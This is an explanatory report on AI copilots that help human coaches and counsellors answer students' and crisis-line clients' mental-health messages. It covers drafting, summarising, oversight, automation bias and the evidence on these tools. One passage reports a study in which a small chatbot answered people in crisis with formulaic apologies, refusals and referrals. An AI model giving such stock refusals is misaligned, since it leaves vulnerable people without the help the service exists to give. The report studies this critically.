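# AI copilots for people who answer students' mental-health messages, and how their use is overseen

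## Who answers students' messages and what the AI does

Some schools and colleges pay for services that let students text someone outside the school about their mental health. This person, the responder, may be a licensed clinician, a school counsellor, a trained coach or a crisis-line volunteer. In some of these services, the responder works with a copilot, an AI system that assists the responder but does not write to the student. The copilot drafts replies, which the responder can send, edit or discard. It may also summarise the student's earlier messages or flag a message as a possible sign of danger. The drafts come from a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it is given.

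The selling point of these copilots is that a person approves every message. How useful that approval is depends a good deal on who the person is and how much of what they see the software has already processed.

### Why schools buy text-based support

The usual explanation is that there are too few counsellors. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026) counted 371 students for each school counsellor in the United States in 2024–25, down from 376 the year before. It recommends 250. (ASCA's state table, *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025*, puts the national figure at 372.) State ratios range from 172 students per counsellor in Vermont to 570 in Arizona.

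The shortage is greatest in elementary and middle schools. Using data from the 35 states that report the two levels separately, ASCA estimates that high schools have 195 to 224 students per counsellor, which meets the recommendation for the first time, while elementary and middle schools have 571 to 694. Text services sell largely to middle and high schools, so the national ratio explains only part of the demand. Some high schools still have no counsellor. *School Counselors Not Available?* (Jargon, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, cites Education Department figures that put the share at 17%.

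Opening hours probably do more than staffing ratios to explain why schools buy these services. Even a fully staffed counselling office closes in the afternoon, and students text at night. Counslr (2026), which sells texting sessions to schools and employers, cites research in which 80% of sessions on a round-the-clock service fell between 7 p.m. and 5 a.m. Buyers give the same reason. In *Hendry County launches a mental health and life-coaching tool for students*, a Fox 4 report, an official from the rural Florida district said that many children have no adult at home in the evening and that the area needs more mental health providers. The district bought Clayful, which connects students with live coaches. Bethel College (2023), in Kansas, bought Counslr to add round-the-clock access to its on-site counselling.

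Sellers also say that texting reaches students who would not otherwise ask for help. In a February announcement, Counslr (2026) cited a study of students who sought support by text or by phone. Among the texters, 50.7% had no previous experience of formal mental health care, compared with 33.3% of the callers. The difference is meaningful if it holds up, but the company chose which study to cite and has a product to sell.

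Sonar, the main service in this section, charged districts $20,000 to $30,000 a year in early 2025, according to Jargon, and districts usually paid from mental-health grants. Griffith (2026) reported in *Baltimore County schools sign on for 3 more years of Talkspace therapy* that the Maryland district had extended its contract with Talkspace, an online therapy company, to September 2029. Students there sent 16,300 messages in the 2024–25 school year.

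Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, list the absence of non-verbal cues among the basic weaknesses of counselling by text, along with practitioner shortages and uneven quality control. A responder cannot hear a flat voice or see that a student has been crying, and has only the words and whatever the software displays next to them.

### Who writes to the student

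In the simplest arrangement, a person answers students' texts without AI. Counslr appears to work this way. The company describes live texting with licensed professionals, who read the messages and write the answers, and who are available within two minutes or by appointment. Neither of its early 2026 announcements mentions AI, but they don't rule it out, so a school that wants to be sure could ask the company.

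At Sonar, students text with people the company calls Wellbeing Coaches, while an AI copilot drafts, summarises and flags in the background. A person must approve each AI output before it takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop.

On Alongside, a platform for grades 4 to 12, students chat with Kiwi, an AI chatbot depicted as a cartoon llama. *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), a risk assessment by the children's media and technology group Common Sense Media with psychiatrists at Stanford, reports that clinicians write the chatbot's prompts and review flagged chats. When a chat suggests serious risk, the software takes the student through a set of structured questions and alerts school staff. EdSurge followed a counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, who received a "severe" alert about an eighth-grader at around seven one evening. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother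 and also called the police. By February of the following school year, she had received 19 severe alerts from a platform with 393 active users, some set off by the same students. The other conversations, including those about breakups, went on without her, as intended, because she has around 360 middle-schoolers to support.

That is called a human on the loop, meaning that the AI acts by itself while people monitor samples, alerts and overall quality. The press often blurs this term with "human in the loop". Education Week (2026) wrote that Alongside and Sonar both "keep humans in the loop", which is fair if the phrase means only that people are somewhere in the system. But a coach at Sonar sees the AI's draft before it can reach a student, whereas no adult can stop a bad sentence from Kiwi before the student receives it.

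Some tools help school staff without entering the conversation with the student. Counsellors around Omaha consult a chatbot built by University of Nebraska professors about possible causes of a student's difficulties and possible solutions, as KMTV reported in *School counselors start turning to AI chatbots to help students*. Edutopia describes a social work director, also responsible for 22 other schools, who used an AI assistant called Lenny to prepare support for a grieving class. These tools are copilots in the broad sense, but they do not suggest replies during a live text conversation, so staff have more time to question their advice.

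### Sonar's coaches and their workload

Sonar began working with its first school in January 2024. Its chief executive, Drew Barvir, told Jargon that the product, then called Sonny, was "like a co-pilot or assistant to the human". In February 2025 the product was available to more than 4,500 middle and high school students in nine districts. By May 2026 it reached more than 25,000 young people in nine states, according to Common Sense Media, and Barvir accepted the same figure in SecondMuse's interview *Meet Sonar* (July 2026).

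The growth looks real, but the two figures count slightly different groups. The earlier one covers only school students, while the later one also includes young people who come through clinics and health systems. The service accepts ages 8 to 26. Both figures count everyone with access, many more people than actually text. At Berryville High School in Arkansas, Jargon found that 175 of 565 students had signed up, and about half of those texted several times a month.

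The coaches are trained paraprofessionals, not licensed clinicians. All have at least an undergraduate degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and many have a master's degree and are working towards a licence. They complete 40 to 60 hours of training, including supervised shadowing, before they support anyone. According to an undated Sonar slide deck, they are contractors who work in shifts under an adolescent psychiatrist and a licensed clinical social worker. Sonar calls its chat support "non-clinical". Akron Children's, a hospital system that partners with Sonar, tells families in *Sonar Wellbeing Coaching for Teens* that the service is neither therapy nor crisis care.

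A licence matters to parents and principals partly because of accountability. A licensed therapist who misses a suicidal crisis can lose the licence and face a lawsuit, as Common Sense Media points out, while an unlicensed coach has no licence to lose. What the law requires of each is a separate matter. The more practical reason is that the coach checks the AI's draft, and people catch the errors they have learned to recognise. If a student with obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps asking whether she has done something terrible, a warm, reassuring draft looks like good support but is the wrong treatment, because reassurance feeds the compulsion. A clinician who treats the disorder would probably see this at once, but someone with a psychology degree and 50 hours of training might not.

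In Common Sense Media's simulated conversations, Sonar's coaches screened effectively for signs of the disorder and steered the tester towards suitable care. The coaches are unlicensed, but Sonar told the assessors that its licensed clinical team monitors conversations in real time and steps in when a case needs more experience. According to Sonar, however, the coaches themselves approve each message.

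Press accounts from 2025 do not make clear how many students one Sonar coach answers at once. Jargon wrote that "Sonar's staff monitors 15 to 25 chats at a time", which could describe each person or the whole team. YPulse repeated the number in *A human-AI texting service is attempting to fill the void* without clarifying it. At the time, Sonar had six people covering 18 hours a day in shifts. If all six worked forty-hour weeks, slightly fewer than two would have been on duty at once on average, so either reading is possible.

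In clearer figures for 2026, Sonar told Common Sense Media that each coach has roughly 15 active threads on average and may have 30 or more within an hour at peak times, typically after school and on weekday evenings. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the older number was also per person. Sonar stresses that only some threads need attention at any moment and that it adjusts staffing when cases become more serious. The first point seems right for texting, where students can leave for an hour and come back. But if 30 students all wanted an answer within the same hour, the coach would have an average of two minutes for each, including reading time.

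### One message, from arrival to reply

The copilot can influence a conversation before the student types anything. Jargon reported that Sonar's AI prompts staff when to check in with a student. At the time of that report, students could also share their social media handles, and the AI would monitor their posts for signs of trouble. In an invented example, a coach gets a prompt one Tuesday evening and texts Josie, a tenth-grader, to ask how school is going. Josie answers, "failed chem again lol. doesnt matter after friday anyway". The rest of the example is based on the functions that Sonar lists, but the order of the steps is a guess, and other services may arrange them differently.

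The software checks Josie's message for risk. "Doesn't matter after Friday" may hint at suicide, or Friday may be the last day of term. If the software flags the message, the coach reads the line as a possible warning and may bring in a clinician. If it doesn't, the message looks like the others about failed tests to a coach who has perhaps fourteen more threads open.

The coach also needs to know Josie's history. Coaches work in shifts, so this one may never have spoken to her, and the copilot provides a summary of her past conversations. Last week Josie told a different coach that her family is moving to another town on Friday. A coach who doesn't know about the move sees an unexplained deadline, but to one who reads about it in the summary, Josie sounds like a girl who has stopped caring about a school she is about to leave. Including the move isn't obviously safer, because it may be what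 is making her desperate, and a coach who thinks it explains Friday may not ask about it.

The AI then drafts a reply that commiserates about chemistry, adds a melting-face emoji and asks what happened in the test. Jargon reported that the AI had learned from earlier chats that teenagers prefer the melting face to the smiley. The reply is friendly and sounds like something Josie's friends would write, but it focuses on chemistry before the coach has decided what the conversation is about. The coach can add a question about Friday, delete the draft and start again, or send it unchanged.

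Pressing send without much thought would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion with too little independent checking. Common Sense Media names this as a risk in Sonar's design, though it rated the service's overall risk as minimal, the lowest risk rating it gave any of the apps.

The reply then becomes part of Josie's history. According to the Sonar slides, the AI creates reports for hand-offs and coaches give feedback on its recommendations, so a coach who notices the gap can report it. But if nobody asked Josie about Friday, the next day's summary cannot include her answer. A person approved every word Josie received, but software influenced when the coach wrote to her, what the coach knew about her and which words were already on the screen.

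### Where the evidence comes from

Very little research examines this arrangement among students. As of May 2026, Common Sense Media had found no peer-reviewed study of Sonar's service. Common Sense Media's own testing is the closest thing to an independent check, and it used a single Sonar test account. The testers wrote as students, so they could judge the messages coaches sent but not how often a coach had fixed a poor draft or approved one without fixing it. Alongside has a peer-reviewed outcome study, but it examined students talking to a chatbot and didn't measure how well coaches check drafts.

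That leaves the company's figures, which are hard to interpret. Sonar has cited a 33% reduction in referrals to clinicians, but in its slides it advertises a 50% increase in timely referrals. Both could be true, depending on what "timely" means. Sonar also claims in the slides a 26% fall in disciplinary incidents, the same percentage that Jargon reported for behaviour infractions at the high school in Berryville. The two figures may share a source, but either way, a fall from one year to the next could have many causes, and there was no comparison school. Sonar says it is discussing randomised trials with academic partners.

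Most of what researchers know about people working with AI drafts therefore comes from crisis lines, online counselling for the general public, and doctors answering patients' messages. Crisis-line volunteers are the closest match to Sonar's coaches, and Sonar recruits from crisis lines. But a volunteer usually talks with a texter only once, while a coach may exchange messages with the same student for months and rely on a summary each time. Doctors are less similar to the coaches because they have clinical training that the coaches lack. Many of the messages doctors answer are also about prescriptions and test results, where a wrong draft is easier to check against a record than a wrong guess about what Josie meant by Friday.

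## How suggested replies are produced and used

The service decides in advance how much of the conversation the language model receives, what instructions go with it and where on the responder's screen the draft will appear. These decisions affect the draft's wording and how much work it takes to reject it, which matters to a coach with fifteen conversations open.

### From a student's message to a draft

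Most drafting copilots follow similar steps. The software first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model works from. It contains the student's latest message, some of the earlier conversation and standing instructions from the service. The instructions might tell the model to write two or three short sentences, acknowledge the student's feelings, ask one open question and never promise secrecy. Some services add a summary of previous conversations or a passage from their clinical guidance.

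The model has no information about the student beyond the prompt, so the draft will lack anything the prompt leaves out, barring a lucky guess. Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for online maths tutors to use, limited what its prompts included. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, the tool's designers sent an outside model only the ten most recent messages, after removing students' and tutors' names. This protects privacy, and ten messages probably provide enough context for a question about fractions.

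Counselling conversations tend to need more context. *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,777 conversations on a WhatsApp crisis line in India, which averaged about 29 messages each. In the example of Josie, the tenth-grader who wrote that chemistry wouldn't matter after Friday, her family's move had come up with a different coach a week earlier. A copilot with a ten-message limit and no summary would draft its reply without that information.

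The model then generates the draft. It tends to produce the most likely text, which here is text typical of supportive messages, so drafts tend to be fluent and warm. They also tend to resemble one another, because the instructions are the same every time and there are few common ways to comfort someone. Drafts read just as smoothly when the model lacks the relevant facts.

Many systems next run the draft through a safety filter, which may be a list of banned phrases or a second model trained to recognise certain kinds of content. If a draft names a method of self-harm or offers a diagnosis, the filter can block it or replace it with a standard reply. But the filter examines only what the draft contains. It would pass a reply that commiserates with Josie about chemistry but fails to ask about Friday, because nothing in the reply is harmful.

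Caution can also make replies worse. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how chatbots answer people in crisis, found many formulaic replies to messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Replies from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often contained an apology, a statement that it couldn't provide the help the person needed, and a recommendation to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to messages about suicidal thoughts got middling scores for appropriateness. A newer small model, gpt-5-nano, did much better, so the problem isn't permanent. These models were answering people directly, and a copilot with a counselling service's own instructions may behave differently.

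If the draft passes the filter, it may appear in the box where the responder types, so that one key press sends it, or in a separate panel, from which the responder has to copy or insert it. The responder then sends, edits or discards it, and the software can record which. LlamaIndex's *Bridging the Gap in Crisis Counseling*, a software company's blog post about a hackathon prototype for counsellors who support young people in crisis, also proposes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating drafts. The ratings could be used to train later models, but they would improve the drafts only as far as the responders' judgement is good. If tired responders approve whatever sounds kind, later models will learn to write drafts that sound kind, whether or not they help the student.

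### Four ways to offer a suggestion

The fastest design shows a complete draft as soon as the student's message arrives. Some systems that draft doctors' replies to patients work this way. Sonar's AI also writes full drafts, but it is unclear from published accounts whether coaches have to request them. When a draft appears automatically, the responder sees a suggested answer alongside the student's message and may never form an independent view of what the student needs. This design seems the most prone to automation bias, though only experiments with deliberately faulty drafts can show how many errors responders miss.

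On the Indian crisis line, counsellors get a full draft only if they request it, so those who know what to say can ignore the copilot. Counsellors tend to request drafts when they are struggling. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, interviewed 20 of the line's counsellors. Eighteen talked about using the copilot when stuck, and 17 about using it when overloaded. Counsellors may most need a draft when they are overloaded, but that may also be when they are least able to check it, so they may not read requested drafts more carefully than unrequested ones.

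In a third design, the responder writes first and the AI then suggests changes. The best-known example, HAILEY, predates ChatGPT. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested it with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online platform where people with mental-health problems support each other. The volunteers replied to posts from people seeking support, and a random half could see HAILEY's suggestions for making a reply more empathic. The replies written with HAILEY scored about 20% higher for empathy expressed in the text. For safety reasons, the researchers ran the experiment away from the live platform and did not ask the people who wrote the posts how the replies made them feel.

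This order helps because the responder has to think about the student before seeing any suggestion. Its drawback is that a rewrite starts from whatever the responder noticed. If a coach answers Josie with a message about chemistry, a more empathic version will probably be kinder but still about chemistry. TalkLife's supporters had little or no training in counselling, so they had more room to improve than Sonar's coaches or licensed clinicians would.

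Koko, another peer-support platform, used GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, to rewrite messages to people seeking help. It did not get their informed consent, and a 2025 essay from the Social Science Research Council discusses the public outcry that followed.

The fourth design offers a short hint or an example and leaves all the writing to the responder. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021) describes such a tool, built for a Dutch helpline. Counsellors there largely agreed that replies take longer to write as a chat becomes more difficult, and that they sometimes get writer's block. The tool represents each passage of text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. It uses these numbers to search past chats for moments like the present one and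 shows the counsellor the closest matches. The counsellor can see how a colleague handled a similar moment, but the colleague's reply would seldom make sense if pasted in whole because it was written for someone else.

Salmi's group later tested the recommender in a randomised trial, *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (2025). Counsellors who had the tool did not report significantly more confidence in their own abilities than those without it. They also often opened it at unhelpful moments, such as after they had already replied. With only a few dozen counsellors, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that hints have a practical weakness, because a busy responder has to stop, read the hint and decide how to use it.

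Pham and colleagues nevertheless suspect that complete drafts speed up replies but make counsellors less engaged. They suggest offering smaller pieces, such as a single empathic sentence or a safety reminder, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether these would save as much time.

### Drafts on a crisis line in India

Their study is the most detailed account so far of drafting in live counselling. The line is free, runs around the clock and answers people on WhatsApp. From 8 March 2025, its counsellors could request a draft at any point in a conversation, and the draft appeared in a separate panel. More than 200 counsellors eventually had the copilot. The researchers collected 94,209 messages from the first seven months, from 108 counsellors who used it. They also surveyed 56 counsellors, interviewed 20 and watched eight at work for about half an hour each.

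The people who text this line are fairly close in age to students. Shah and colleagues analysed 75,777 conversations that counsellors conducted without AI assistance. The client's age was known in only about a third of them, and 65% of those clients were under 25. About 10,000 of the conversations touched on exams or studying. The counsellors are less like those in American school services. About 82% of those surveyed had postgraduate qualifications in psychology, whereas Sonar requires an undergraduate degree in a related field. They also work on a crisis line, while a coach who has texted with the same student since September may notice a wrong tone that a stranger would not.

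All but one of the 56 counsellors rated the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and 89% said they were likely to keep using it. About 84% agreed that it helped them structure their sentences, 80% that it made them more efficient, and 79% that it reduced their stress. Most also thought it had improved their skills, which is harder to judge from a survey. Only 54% agreed that the move to the copilot fitted their approach to counselling, so quite a few apparently found it useful but not a natural way to work.

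These answers probably make the copilot look somewhat better than it was. The survey ran in April and May 2025, soon after the launch, and went only to the 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so it missed anyone who gave up sooner. The line's leadership also helped to recruit participants, and Swaminathan, the corresponding author, owns shares in two mental-health companies, Daybreak Health and Cerebral. The answers still have some value, and the response rate of 81% is good.

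When the survey asked an open question about problems, 13 of the 56 respondents mentioned repetitive drafts, 10 mentioned missing context, and six complained that the copilot moved too quickly to solutions. Seventeen answered "none". The researchers treat these counts as minimums because the survey did not ask about each problem separately. The interviews support this, as 11 of the 20 interviewees talked about repetition, eight about missing context, and nine about solutions offered too early. One counsellor had seen the copilot "jumping to [coping mechanisms] way too soon".

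The first two complaints are unsurprising for a system that applies the same instructions to only part of the conversation. Suggesting solutions too early may be a more serious problem with teenagers. If a student writes that she hates going home and gets a breathing exercise in reply, she may conclude that the coach doesn't want to hear why.

Yet 14 of the 20 interviewees also said the copilot had caught something they had missed. One counsellor had not noticed that a client's husband was absent, and said that noticing it changed their whole perspective on the case. The model processes every word in its prompt, including details a tired person might skim over, but it has no access to anything outside it.

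Counsellors disagreed most about high-risk conversations. Eleven of those surveyed volunteered suicide and self-harm as the cases where the copilot helped most, while eight said it helped least in those cases. Nine of the 20 counsellors with less than six months' experience agreed that it helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with six of the seven with more than three years' experience. One newcomer said that in a high-risk case they would concentrate fully on the client, and could write a better reply than the copilot's in the time they would spend waiting for it. The groups are small, but this is discouraging for a service that hopes drafts will make up for inexperience in dangerous conversations.

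### What the counsellors changed

To study the edits, Pham and colleagues excluded drafts that counsellors had rejected or barely changed, which left 27,778 messages. They used another language model, GPT-4.1, to compare each draft with the message the counsellor sent and label the differences. A message could have several labels. People checked a random sample of the labels.

The most common change was to remove a question, which happened in 55.0% of the edited messages. Counsellors changed a question in another 25.7% or so, with some overlap. They removed statements of empathy in 33.5% and added them in only 7.5%. In 16.5% they made the message more specific, for example by mentioning something the client had said earlier. (The percentages are slightly higher than the published counts imply. The 14,856 messages with a question removed are 53.5% of 27,778, so the researchers seem to have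 used a base of about 27,020.)

Some of the counsellors the researchers observed cut or softened questions early in a conversation to build trust and let the client lead. This makes sense if the copilot ends nearly every draft with a question, because a person who has just described something painful may feel interrogated. Other counsellors liked the questions. In a student service, a deleted question will sometimes be one that would have revealed a risk, so a high rate of removal doesn't by itself mean that the edits are improvements.

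The cuts to empathy are more surprising, because counsellors mentioned empathic phrasing more often than any other benefit in the survey's open answers. The most likely explanation is that the phrases became repetitive. "I can only imagine how hard this must be" works the first time, but by the fourth it sounds impersonal, and a counsellor would reasonably cut it. Clients on the line had begun asking counsellors whether they were AI even before the copilot arrived, which gave counsellors another reason to avoid stock phrases.

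A few heavy users may account for much of this pattern. Of the 28 counsellors interviewed or observed, two had each requested more than 10,000 drafts by March 2026, while seven had requested fewer than 100. Pham and colleagues do not report edits for each counsellor. One heavy user who habitually deletes the closing question could alone move the average.

### Measuring an edit with BLEU

The researchers decided which drafts counted as barely altered with a score called BLEU. Researchers at IBM introduced it in 2002 to grade machine translation, and it measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. With the draft as the reference, one takes the message that the counsellor sent and works out what fraction of its single words also appear in the draft. One then does the same for its sequences of two, three and four words. If these fractions are p1, p2, p3 and p4, then

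BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the sent message is at least as long as the draft and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the draft's word count and c is the sent message's. Identical texts of ordinary length score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.

Pham and colleagues treated a score above 0.9 as no substantial edit. They looked at examples and found that such pairs typically differed only in punctuation or a few words. That seems a sensible rule for sorting tens of thousands of messages, but a few words can matter a great deal. Suppose the copilot drafts this for Josie:

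"Ugh, failing a test you studied for is the worst, and it makes sense that you feel done with the whole thing. I'm glad you told me tonight. Do you want to tell me more about chemistry?"

The coach changes the last word to "Friday" and sends the message. Ignoring punctuation, 37 of the 38 words match, as do 36 of the 37 two-word sequences, 35 of the 36 three-word sequences and 34 of the 35 four-word sequences. The score is 0.97, so the message would count as barely edited, even though the change turns small talk about a test into a question about possible suicide risk. If the coach deletes the last question instead, every remaining word matches, but the brevity penalty lowers the score to 0.73 and the message counts as edited. BLEU is a poor guide to how much an edit matters because it measures how much of the wording changed.

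When the Indian counsellors did edit, they usually rewrote a lot. Each of the five most common kinds of edit had an average score between 0.47 and 0.53.

The researchers excluded 70.5% of the 94,209 messages from the edit analysis. This group combines drafts that counsellors barely changed with drafts they rejected altogether, and neither the paper nor its supplement separates the two. The acceptance rate, meaning the share of drafts sent with no substantial change, was therefore at most 70.5%, though readers could easily mistake that figure for the rate itself. If half of the excluded drafts were rejections, the acceptance rate was about 35%.

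Even an exact acceptance rate would be hard to interpret. A counsellor may send a draft unchanged because it was good, or because four other people were waiting and it looked fine at a glance, and the log would be the same either way. Measuring the time between when the draft appears and when the counsellor clicks "send" would help a little, since nobody reads and considers 38 words in two seconds, but a long delay may only mean that the counsellor was busy in another chat. Edits are ambiguous too. A counsellor who deletes the final question from every draft to sound less like a machine will produce thousands of edited messages without necessarily thinking about any of them.

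If a vendor tells a school that coaches send 80% of drafts unedited, the school should ask who has compared a sample of those drafts with the conversations they answered.

### Effects on responders, messages and clients

Most of the Indian evidence covers whether responders found the copilot useful, how stressed they felt and what they edited. Pham and colleagues did not measure whether clients felt better or were satisfied, and they say that counsellors' acceptance isn't enough to show that care has improved. The Dutch trial's main result also concerns how counsellors felt about their own work. Reducing responders' stress is a benefit, especially in a job that people leave because it exhausts them, but the replies students receive could get worse even if coaches are calmer.

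Evidence about the messages themselves is weaker than it first appears. Pham and colleagues write that earlier work on the same Indian line found that counsellors with a copilot provided better counselling on 23 separate measures. This would be the most relevant result in the field if it held up, but they give it one sentence and no reference, and don't say what the measures were, who did the rating or whether the raters knew which conversations had involved AI. The claim deserves little weight until someone publishes those details. A much better documented experiment supports HAILEY's effect on expressed empathy, but it covers only one quality of a message, among untrained volunteers.

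*Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of AI systems for emotional support, found that many studies concentrated on accuracy, text quality and human-like fluency, and paid less attention to clinically important measures. Researchers are still working out what evidence exists on AI in crisis lines. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, published in August 2026, is a plan for a review and does not yet have results.

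*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study from general medicine, suggests why good ratings aren't enough to show that a tool improves care. At two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and could then revise the plan. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But physicians at the clinics, who had examined the same patients, saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests did not show that the workers were detecting significantly more illness.

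Student outcomes can be measured at least in tutoring. J-PAL reports that in the randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, 66% of students whose tutors had the tool passed a short test at the end of the lesson, compared with 62% of the others. Students of lower-rated and less experienced tutors gained the most. The trial is the best evidence that suggestions to an adult can help the student they are chatting with, and it gives some reason for optimism about coaches with limited training.

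Maths tutoring is an easier case, though, because a tutor and a researcher can both check whether an answer is right. A comparable trial in a student text service would have to assign the copilot to only some coaches, then ask the students weeks later how they were doing, including those who had stopped replying.

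## Summaries of past conversations and clinical guidance

A common complaint about drafts on the Indian crisis line is that they lack context, which is likely to be a bigger problem when a conversation goes on for months. A student who has texted a coach most weeks since September may have sent hundreds of messages. A coach starting a shift won't read them all, so the copilot summarizes them. It may also look up guidance, such as the service's protocol for self-harm, and apply it to the student's case. If the language model writes its draft from the same summary the coach reads, a mistake in the summary affects both the draft and the coach's understanding of the case.

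### Condensing months of messages

The simplest method is to put the whole history into the prompt and ask the model to summarize it in, say, ten bullet points. Long histories used to exceed what a model could process. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested a tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments), including both the doctors' notes and the summary. One physician complained that the tool had room for only two notes. Newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a year of one student's texts should now fit easily, though Kahl and colleagues warn that longer inputs cost more and can confuse the model.

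The alternative is a rolling summary. When new messages arrive, the model receives them with the previous summary and writes an updated version. This takes little compute, but a detail missing from one version is unlikely to return in the next, because the model no longer receives the original message.

With either method, the model may both report what the student said (extraction) and suggest what it means (interpretation). If a student writes, "my dad took my phone again so i cant text after 9", then "Father took her phone, not for the first time" is extraction. "Controlling father" is interpretation, and perhaps an unfair one if he only wants her to sleep. The two look the same as bullet points. A coach can check the extraction against the message in seconds, but the interpretation is harder to judge because the coach knows the family only through texts. Interpretations can also be wrong.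 *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* includes a report of an AI note that described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't.

### CAIA's seven functions

CAIA (Counselling AI Assistant) is a German system for email counselling that puts most of its interpretation in separate panels. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers and software developers designed it with practising counsellors. Counsellors write their own emails, and CAIA offers seven functions alongside the correspondence.

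| Function | What it produces | When it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | A descriptive title, shown next to the client's own, which may just be "Help" | Once, after the first message |
| Counselling brief | The client's goals, both stated and implied | After each client message |
| Counselling history | A dated summary of every message | After each message from either side |
| Current situation overview | Facts about housing, education, work, family and health from the client's latest message | After each client message |
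| Social network graph | A diagram of the people in the client's life and how they relate to one another | After each client message |
| Hypotheses | Possible explanations for patterns in the client's relationships, in conditional wording | After each client message |
| Methodological suggestions | Ideas for the next step, such as a question or a task | After each client message |

Steigerwald and colleagues class the first five as mainly extraction and the last two as interpretation. The boundary is less clear than that, because the brief includes implied goals, which the model has to infer. Even a subject line involves a choice, and Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026) point out in *From "Help" to Helpful*, a study of such subject lines, that technically correct output can still be inappropriate in counselling. "Girl, 15, steals from mother" might be accurate, but it could turn the counsellor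 against the girl before they open her email.

The brief, the history and the situation overview link their points to the client's own words. A small quotation mark follows a bullet point. Hovering over the mark shows the source passage, and clicking it opens the message at that passage. This makes an invented fact fairly easy to catch if the counsellor is suspicious enough to check the source.

The correspondence stays on the left of the screen, and counsellors can open one optional panel at a time on the right. They can edit the AI's text, and earlier versions remain below the newest one. This is useful because the situation overview draws only on the latest message. If a client writes in March that she is sleeping at a friend's house and doesn't mention it in April, April's overview may not include it, but the counsellor can scroll down to March's.

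### How the system finds guidance

Six of the seven functions use retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant passages from a chosen document collection and giving them to the language model before it writes. The software splits the documents into passages and searches them as the Dutch helpline's tool searched past chats, by comparing lists of numbers. The query is the new message or a search phrase based on it. A common measure is cosine similarity:

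similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list of numbers for the query and p is the list for a passage. To get q · p, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. Dividing by the lists' overall sizes, |q| and |p|, keeps large numbers from dominating the score. Passages close in meaning to the query score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. The software adds the few highest-scoring passages to the prompt with the client's messages.

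The model then has to apply the passages to the case. If a student writes that she hasn't eaten lunch all week, the search might fetch a page on eating disorders that recommends asking about other meals, and the model could suggest asking about breakfast and dinner. That would be sensible unless she is skipping lunch because she has run out of money. The model relies on what the search returns, and the collection may have ten pages on eating disorders but none on students who can't afford lunch.

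CAIA has one set of documents on general counselling principles for all six functions, and a separate set for each function. The hypotheses can therefore draw on systemic counselling, which looks for the sources of a problem in relationships, without mixing in advice from a rival approach. Steigerwald and colleagues chose this structure because the counselling literature contains conflicting views, and a model given all of them could make contradictory recommendations. Each counselling organisation can also have its own documents and instructions.

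The social network graph doesn't use retrieval. When the designers tried giving it counselling literature, people with no connection to the client appeared in the diagram.

### The CAIA field test

Thirty-four professional counsellors used CAIA for four weeks. Nine came from bke, Germany's national association for educational and family counselling, and 14 from DigiSucht, a federally funded addiction service. The other 11 had recently completed a course in online counselling. Thirteen trained students played the clients, working from written case descriptions and improvising the details. The counsellors and students exchanged 321 messages in 36 email threads, from which CAIA generated 1,257 outputs.

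The software logged 1,128 panel openings by the 31 counsellors who agreed to tracking, including openings of two ordinary tools, one for notes and one for highlighting. Counsellors opened the methodological suggestions most often, at 16.8% of openings. The hypotheses accounted for 15.8%, the history for 15.0%, the brief for 13.1%, the situation overview for 12.7% and the graph for 11.7%. Counsellors had an interpretive panel open in about 26% of the sessions in which they typed replies, compared with 18% for the extraction panels.

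So counsellors seem to have wanted ideas more than reminders, which isn't surprising, since threads averaged nine messages and the counsellor had written nearly half of them. The history became more popular as threads grew longer, and Steigerwald and colleagues suggest that summaries may be most useful when a new counsellor takes over a case or after a long gap. Both are routine in student texting services that work in shifts, but the field test wasn't designed to study them. The counts probably also overstate everyday interest, because the researchers had asked counsellors to explore the tools and write down what they thought.

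Counsellors left 58 comments on the AI functions, 25 positive and 33 negative. The history received five positive comments and one negative. The graph received one positive comment and 14 negative ones, partly because it gave people the wrong roles and showed one institution as two. Counsellors also opened the graph less as threads went on. They complained that in the other extraction functions the AI had "entered information with no basis in the message content" or missed something crucial.

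Steigerwald and colleagues conclude that errors quickly undermine trust. The graph supports this, but the hypotheses fit it less well, because counsellors kept opening them even though they drew seven negative comments and three positive ones. A counsellor who finds a hypothesis superficial may still think of a better one while disagreeing with it, but a graph that shows the client's aunt as her mother doesn't have that benefit.

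The comments don't provide an error rate, because counsellors may have noticed mistakes without reporting them and presumably missed others. CAIA ran on a fairly small model, Mistral Small 3.1, so a stronger model might make fewer mistakes. More importantly, the researchers measured use and the clients were actors, so they couldn't find out whether CAIA helps people who need counselling.

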